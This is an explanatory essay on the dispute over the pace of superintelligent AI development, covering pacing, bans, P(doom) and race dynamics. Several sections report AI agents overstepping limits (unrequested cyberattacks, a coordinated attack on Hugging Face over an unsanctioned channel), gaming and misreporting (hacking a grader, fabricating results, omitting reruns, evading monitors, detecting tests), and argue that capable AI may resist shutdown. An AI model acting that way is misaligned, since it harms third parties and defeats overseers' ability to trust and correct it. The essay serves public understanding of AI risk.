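# Is the course toward superintelligent AI too dangerous to accept?

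## What is being disputed, and who holds which position?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about whether how fast and in what way they are doing so puts everyone else in unacceptable danger. Critics think the present course is unacceptable, though they want different remedies. Optimists think it is acceptable, or at least better than slowing down, though some concede that the danger is large.

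In the autumn of 2026, the disagreement emerged among the people building AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had argued for years that a firm could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. On 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies now had to improve their models more slowly. Over nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

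A second essay by Amodei, published on 30 November, drew criticism from opposing sides. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups cannot. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thought the plan far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says he wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible.

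### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, so superintelligence lies some way beyond it. The term has recently gained a looser meaning in Washington, where an executive order rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). That usage would include ordinary chatbots and has little to do with the systems at issue here.

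Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A system that does what its makers intend might still serve everyone else badly. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warned on 30 November that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important. P(doom) is a person's estimated probability that advanced AI causes such a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes that figure alongside a survey of thousands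 of AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. The median answer was 5 to 10%, depending on the wording, but the average was between 15 and 20% because a minority gave very high numbers. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey also counted outcomes about as bad as extinction.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. It comes in degrees, as Amodei explains in a passage that Lifland quotes. Companies have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips, and few people find this alarming. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, and that successor the next, with no human intervening or understanding the process. AI cannot do that yet, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon, and that any company letting it happen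 would be acting dangerously.

### What "acceptable" means

Whether someone finds a risk acceptable depends on how likely they think a catastrophe is, or their P(doom), and on the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls this acceptable-risk threshold the Faust parameter, and economists and philosophers have tried to calculate it. A person goes ahead when P(doom) is below the threshold. Suppose two engineers agree that P(doom) is 10%. If one would go ahead at anything under 20% and the other would stop at 1%, they disagree about whether to continue even though they agree about how likely a catastrophe is.

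People with different estimates of the risk can also take the same side. Two employees of AI companies who support a legal ban on superintelligence gave their reasons in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should be gambling on which. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path. Scholz's reason depends on a high P(doom), while Cerón Uribe's would still hold if P(doom) were fairly modest.

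Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the alternatives. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. Someone who would accept an unavoidable 10% risk might refuse it if a two-year delay would reduce it to 5%. The same person might oppose the delay if it let a more careless developer build superintelligence first.

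Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei has to believe this. Anthropic's strategy is to compete at the frontier to pull the whole industry toward better practices, and Mowshowitz argues that this makes sense only if careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to acceptable levels. He finds even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

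### From the pause letter to November 2026

Public calls for restraint go back more than three years:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a single sentence that ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.
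- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing it.
- March 2026: Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), until Congress legislates to protect the public from AI.
- July 2026: employees of AI companies asked the US government to support deliberate pacing.
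- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's first essay followed within days, and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence later in the month.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published his second essay and OpenAI proposed shared limits on superintelligence. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

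The labs did not pause in 2023, and Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then". The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so in his view researchers would have learned little from a pause. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, which makes it worth slowing down to study them. The official response has been mild so far. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

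AI has changed a great deal in the meantime. By December 2026 it has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most important open questions in mathematics, which the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for almost a century. Unreleased Claude models have found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power. Amodei says progress sped up drastically around the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was playing a growing part in building the next AI. He also points to an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets no one had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work.

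### The range of positions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments and companies to stop pursuing superintelligence. They argue in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, that superintelligence built on the current trajectory will, with high probability, kill everyone and ruin the long-term future too, so humanity should back off from it for the foreseeable future. Their case rests on a very high P(doom), not on insuring against a remote danger, and they say they are no friends of the precautionary principle. A reader who doubts their estimate therefore has much less reason to accept the remedy.

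The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it permanently illegal under American law to develop or deploy superintelligence. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

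*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit some AI well short of superintelligence in the usual sense. According to the sponsors' summary, it covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Most people in the field call AI that merely matches humans AGI. The Associated Press described the bill more narrowly, as covering systems that exceed human ability. A separate clause covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. In September, the Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and it has not become law.

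Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, its best-known advocate, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* takes a similar position, describing it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI" while calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

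Lifland's proposal is between pacing and prohibition. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Much of his disagreement with Amodei is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so he doubts a domestic slowdown can be enough.

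A third group regards AI as transformative but manageable. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society as deeply as electricity did, but over decades, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They think this leaves time for ordinary regulation and for making institutions more resilient. They dispute that AI will suddenly leap to an uncontrollable superintelligence, so the question of how much extinction risk to tolerate hardly arises for them in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares give it.

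Accelerationists want AI sooner. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues on moral grounds that delay kills people whom AI would have saved. He wrote in his 2023 manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", a line that Hyams (2026) quotes and attacks in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*. President Trump's case is about national power. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said on 13 September, and he dismissed the new warnings as the work of "negative forces", Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

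Sacks argues that if labs believe the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. His argument is about who should act, and it depends little on whether P(doom) is 1% or 30%. Amodei answers that only a law can bind every company. Sacks also doubts the alarm itself. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that he suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

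### Divisions inside each camp

Optimists need not think the risk is small. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that even a high probability of catastrophe can be worth accepting for people alive today, who will otherwise die of age or disease. A few people go further and question whether an AI takeover would be a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI by trial and reward), who asked an audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and then said, "I mean, is it so bad?" They also cite a New York Times account in which Google co-founder Larry Page told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete and the best would win. A high P(doom) does little to persuade someone with Sutton's outlook, because he does not value the outcome as the critics do.

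Critics are often enthusiasts for technology. Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", after it has massively improved its understanding, and that a future locked into this century's values would be dystopian. Lifland wants to wait until people know with high confidence how to build such systems safely. They differ here from Sanders and Casar, whose ban has no end date. Other critics do not base their case on extinction. Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed, is on the board of a political group that favours AI guardrails. He is as worried about jobs, children's mental health, inequality and surveillance as about a takeover, and considers any one of these dangers too great to ignore.

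Party affiliation doesn't reliably predict where people stand. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into AI's existential risk. Democrats in Congress agreed in September that the matter was urgent but, according to Basu, had no common view of what to do. The labs are divided too. VandeHei and Allen write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some of them want to stop training new ones.

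## Why do critics expect superintelligence to go wrong, and why do others doubt it?

Critics who fear extinction mostly rely on the same short argument. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, gives a clear version of it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes three claims:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the kinds of thinking that would help it take over the world.
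2. People could build one in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless they make sure that its goals closely match human values, or whatever values they want it to serve, it may develop very different goals and put those ahead of human welfare.

If all three are true, anyone who keeps building more capable AI without solving alignment risks creating a superintelligence in conflict with humanity, and humanity could lose. Two people can accept every step of this argument and still disagree about whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 90%.

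Häggström disagrees with the common objection that a program without a body can't do much harm. He points out that companies already give AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) access to the internet. He also thinks an AI that was good enough at persuasion could get people to do its physical work.

### Can a machine far outthink people?

Häggström bases this claim on two assumptions. The first is that evolution is imperfect and probably left humans well short of the highest possible intelligence. The second is that thinking is a form of information processing, which a computer can do as well as a brain.

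The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, adds some engineering detail in *The Problem*. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The width of the birth canal limits the size of the human brain, but developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. AI has also passed through the human range very quickly in some fields. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and was far better than any human player three days later.

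Some sceptics think superintelligence is a story that people have mistaken for a forecast. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), trace the idea to 1990s science fiction, particularly that of Vernor Vinge, who imagined AI leaping from human level to something with its own interests, which would then either eliminate humanity or give people godlike powers. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly argues that the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype both depend on broken metaphors, which draw public concern to the wrong things.

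Where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Häggström adds that most arguments for denying today's AI "real" intelligence would, with small changes, show that humans lack it too. It has also become harder to treat human ability as a ceiling since AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A better reason for doubt is that the critics' argument depends on machines being far better than humans at planning and persuasion in the real world, and there is less evidence for that than for their ability in mathematics. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, while nobody can grade a plan for gaining power over people until someone tries it.

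### How soon could it happen?

Häggström concedes that timing is much more open to reasonable debate. In 2025 he noted that many experts had cut their forecasts from decades to less than ten years. The shortest forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, in which each gain in AI speeds up the next.

Amodei's claim that this has been happening since about the summer of 2026 has some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and faster growth in computing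 power did not explain the change. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. Outsiders can't check it properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

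METR's report still changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. METR's report was the biggest single reason their forecasts changed, so these dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate about one company.

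Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The lab's position became less clear after an interview published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

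*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new post-training technique and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of data. The researchers compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that technique.

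Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after adjusting for that and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by luck, and Sol's write-up did not mention this. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper during training but still failed to match it fully, so the difficulty lies in both having ideas and carrying them out.

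These results conflict less than they appear to, because METR measured how much faster a company moves when AI helps its researchers, while Epoch measured whether AI could do a whole project alone. A team could well double its pace by giving AI the programming and routine experiments while humans still choose what to try and check the answers. The gap between speeding up research and doing it alone may also close. Epoch's experiment covered only one task, and Owen and Bye themselves call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The evidence makes it reasonable to think that superintelligence could come soon, but it does not yet show AI running its own development.

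### Would faster AI change the world faster?

Narayanan and Kapoor think many people move too quickly from what AI can do to what it will do to society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. The word "normal" caused some confusion, so they explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it did not mean mundane or predictable.

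They restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warnings of it. They still expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They think the analysis should start with such delays, because people can also work on making trials faster.

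They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks a computer can grade and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Epoch found a smaller gap in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI on jobs their colleagues do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best models scored 65% on average. One Epoch researcher had tried something similar with his own tasks in February, and AI failed all of them.

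Slow adoption gives a society time to adjust to new products, but it gives much less protection against a system that escapes human control inside the company that built it. A hospital has to adopt AI before AI can change how it treats patients. AI companies, however, already use their most capable models internally, and a superintelligence that could obtain its own computing power would not need anyone to adopt it. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that alignment should be only one of many defences. They call resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of the other defences.

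In practice, the doubters are closer to the critics than the argument about timing suggests. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) accepts that alignment remains unsolved and calls for preventing both autonomous AI control of critical systems and unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

### Why might its goals conflict with ours?

Critics do not assume that a superintelligence would hate people. Their reasoning depends on two older ideas about goals.

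The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence. The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Greater intelligence would make it better at producing paperclips, but on this view intelligence alone would not give it a reason to stop and do something more worthwhile.

Instrumental convergence means that very different final goals lead to many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The ball stays at the bottom if someone switches the AI off or gives it a different goal, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent both, even with no survival instinct.

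MIRI expects companies to build systems that pursue goals in this way because such systems are useful. Stockfish, the best chess program, changes its plans whenever an opponent interferes with them, but it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. An AI needs similar persistence to complete a long and difficult project, and that persistence makes it dangerous if it has the wrong goal.

Aaronson wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, and put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He rejects the practical version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks knowledge tends to improve people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and he cites the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He accepts that a superintelligence might master all of moral philosophy without ever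 questioning its goal of making paperclips, but he thinks it would take some effort to produce one like that. He also doubts that powerful AI will have a single goal. ChatGPT's goal, for example, could be described as being helpful or as predicting the next piece of text, and either description would be partly right.

Critics reply that understanding a value is different from having it. MIRI points out that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. Aaronson's evidence also comes entirely from humans, who share much of their psychology before anyone educates them. His doubt about single goals seems stronger to me than his hope about moral learning, but it is limited because a system with several loosely connected goals could still use money and computing power for most of them.

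In 2023, Aaronson thought it entirely plausible that AI would transform civilisation as a set of tools, no more able to plot against people than Windows 11. Companies have since moved from chatbots to agents that work for long periods on their own, so this possibility is now harder to rely on.

Amodei makes a different complaint, about method. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how often "clean-sounding stories" about it turn out to be wrong. Developers train a model in millions of environments, and what it carries over to new situations has repeatedly surprised researchers. Häggström quotes the passage in *Full speed ahead!* and replies that nobody ever denied there were complications. If Amodei has learned something in the lab that makes the theory likely to fail in humanity's favour, Häggström says, he owes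 everyone an explanation of what it is. Häggström has a point, because being unpredictable doesn't make a system safe, but Amodei's complaint does count against anyone who is nearly certain of disaster.

### No second attempt

Engineers have learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators work out what failed and manufacturers change the design. If a superintelligence took control, nobody would be able to investigate and fix the mistake, which is why critics give so much weight to irreversibility. A method that fails one time in twenty may be acceptable when people can recover from the failure, but not when the failure is permanent.

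Developers get today's models to behave by letting them fail, correcting them and trying again. MIRI argues that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not appear in systems too weak to do serious harm, so developers would first face those problems when failure was already fatal. MIRI calls this the problem of the "first critical try".

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, gives the best-known reply. He expects AI to develop gradually, with engineers devising countermeasures as problems appear. Developers would learn something from each generation of systems about the next, so there would be no single moment when everything had to work. Aaronson hoped for much the same when he compared AI safety to aviation safety and nuclear safety. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's essay, doubted that an AI could behave perfectly for years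 while waiting for its chance to take over, because he thought modern AI can't do anything perfectly. If he is right, a deceptive system would slip up and people would notice.

MIRI agrees that the first deceptive systems will be bad at deception, but expects observers to see their clumsy attempts and conclude that there is little to worry about. Developers may also train a model to stop showing the thoughts they consider dangerous, which can hide the thoughts without removing them. The gradualist reply is strongest if capabilities grow slowly enough for people to study each failure before the next generation arrives. If AI really is doubling the pace of its own development, people will have less time to study those failures.

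### What AI systems have done so far

Researchers now have evidence from real AI agents on some of these questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases fabricating results or trying to hide what they had done.

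In the incident that alarmed people most, OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack over several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, using a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports thousands of agents and more than 70,000 messages. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in late August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

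Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried about what the same behaviour would mean in a more capable system. Agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

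Many critics felt that the HuggingFace hack had proved them right. Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it was "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels at once than he had thought possible. Cotra, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one people get.

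The incident shows that agents pursuing an ordinary objective can work together towards it in ways that nobody asked for, and that OpenAI's training did not prevent this. It does not show that the agents had any lasting goal of their own, since they seem to have been trying to do well on a task that someone had set them. A gradualist can also point out that people survived the failure, studied it and began making changes. OpenAI has promised to improve its training, supervision and response to incidents. But researchers told Axios that better security controls would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

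Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In November 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document setting out the model's test results and risks. It reported more signs that the model could detect when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). Häggström had argued a year earlier that testing becomes circular once models can detect tests, because people can trust the results only if they already trust the model.

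Other results are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) says that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, although in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) that its model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though the same checks caught it cheating many times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July 2026 was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning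 threshold.

Critics are right that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model may have detected the test, while bad behaviour counts either way. But if they apply this reasoning too strictly, no test could ever reassure them. Safety assessments would have to rely more on evidence from ordinary use or from inside the models.

### From "may" to "very probably"

Häggström argues only that a misaligned superintelligence may turn against people, and he judges the current risk to be well into double-digit percentages. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments don't intervene aggressively and soon.

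To reach that conclusion, they also need the claim they make in *Are you just pessimistic?*, another part of their book's online supplement, that current methods give people very little ability to choose what kind of future a superintelligence would steer towards, and that most possible futures are bad. They compare a good outcome to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple. Anyone could make up hundreds of stories in which this comes true, but it is so specific that it won't happen unless something powerful is trying to bring it about. They think a future in which a superintelligence looks after human beings is specific in the same way, so they refuse to settle on a forecast halfway between the hopeful stories and the gloomy ones.

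Critics have a low opinion of current methods because engineers write a learning algorithm, which then produces a network whose workings they mostly don't understand. MIRI distinguishes between choosing the right goal (outer alignment) and getting a chosen goal into the system at all (inner alignment), and considers inner alignment the more basic problem. Its main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, which gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, training might give an AI goals that match what its developers want only until it becomes powerful enough to satisfy those goals in some other way.

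Both comparisons have weaknesses. Nobody is trying to bring about eight purple whales, but many people are trying to make AI serve human beings, and the dispute is over whether they will succeed. MIRI itself says that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also examine and retrain a model before releasing it, although MIRI doubts that this would work on a superintelligence. Amodei's warning about clean-sounding stories applies most strongly here, because a figure above 90% requires confidence about how training will turn out in a kind of system that nobody has yet observed. The behavior of AI agents in 2026 supports Häggström's "may" much better than it supports "very probably".

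Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their policy depends on the higher number. They say that someone who listened to both sides and put the odds of extinction at about fifty-fifty would already have far more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

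## Why do critics distrust companies and governments to handle the danger?

Many critics would oppose the present course even if alignment could be solved with a few years of careful work, because they doubt that anyone will take those years. A company that slows down may lose to one that doesn't, and governments react slowly. Even an AI that did exactly what its users wanted could help some of them do terrible things.

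### Why careful developers might still rush

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between working carefully and rushing. Each values being first to build superintelligence, without a catastrophe, at 100 points. Each values the other getting there first, again without a catastrophe, at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If both are careful, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and each is equally likely to be first. If only one rushes, it will certainly be first, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 30%. If both rush, the chance is still 30% and they are again equally likely to win. Each can then expect these scores on average:

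| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 63, B 63 | A 28, B 70 |
| **A rushes** | A 70, B 28 | A 49, B 49 |

If B is careful, A gains by rushing (70 instead of 63). If B rushes, A gains even more by rushing (49 instead of 28). B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 49 each, when they could have had 63 each by both being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Together the developers triple the risk for everyone else, even though neither is reckless or wants a catastrophe.

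Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

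When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. A team with a lead of 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.2 if enmity is at its maximum, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

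More competitors can make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leader's lead. If enmity is at its maximum and skill varies over the same range as safety, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge of the teams' skill also makes the race more dangerous, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the figures fall to 50% and 80%. A team that knows a rival is just behind it cuts its safety to almost nothing, while a team that doesn't know its rivals' skill chooses an intermediate level of safety.

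These percentages come from harsh assumptions and are not forecasts. In the model, there are no laws or agreements and safety only slows a team down, whereas real companies sometimes win customers by being careful. The model is more useful for showing that a bigger lead, fewer competitors or less hostility between them would help.

Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, disputes the comparison with an arms race. She argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), and the next year in *Time*, that the AI itself may win the race, so even a selfish developer can end up worse off by rushing. She compares the race to a crowd crossing thin ice towards riches on the far shore, where one person's sprint could put everyone in the water.

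The table changes if rushing carries a 60% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. A then gets only 40 by rushing against a careful B, compared with 63 for being careful too. Above about 37%, each developer does best by doing whatever the other does, so two developers who trusted each other would both be careful without anyone forcing them.

Grace's objection weakens the claim that a race is inevitable, but it doesn't remove the danger. A developer who expects its rival to rush will still rush, because its payoff is 28 if it rushes and 16 if it is careful. The developers who think the risk is lowest have the most reason to rush, so one optimistic company can push several worried ones to rush too.

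### Inadequate institutions

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives reasons to doubt that governments will solve problems like this one, even though they exist partly to do so. The book is about when an outsider should expect a society to have already made an obvious improvement. Share prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it, but in many other areas nobody who could correct a mistake would gain by doing so.

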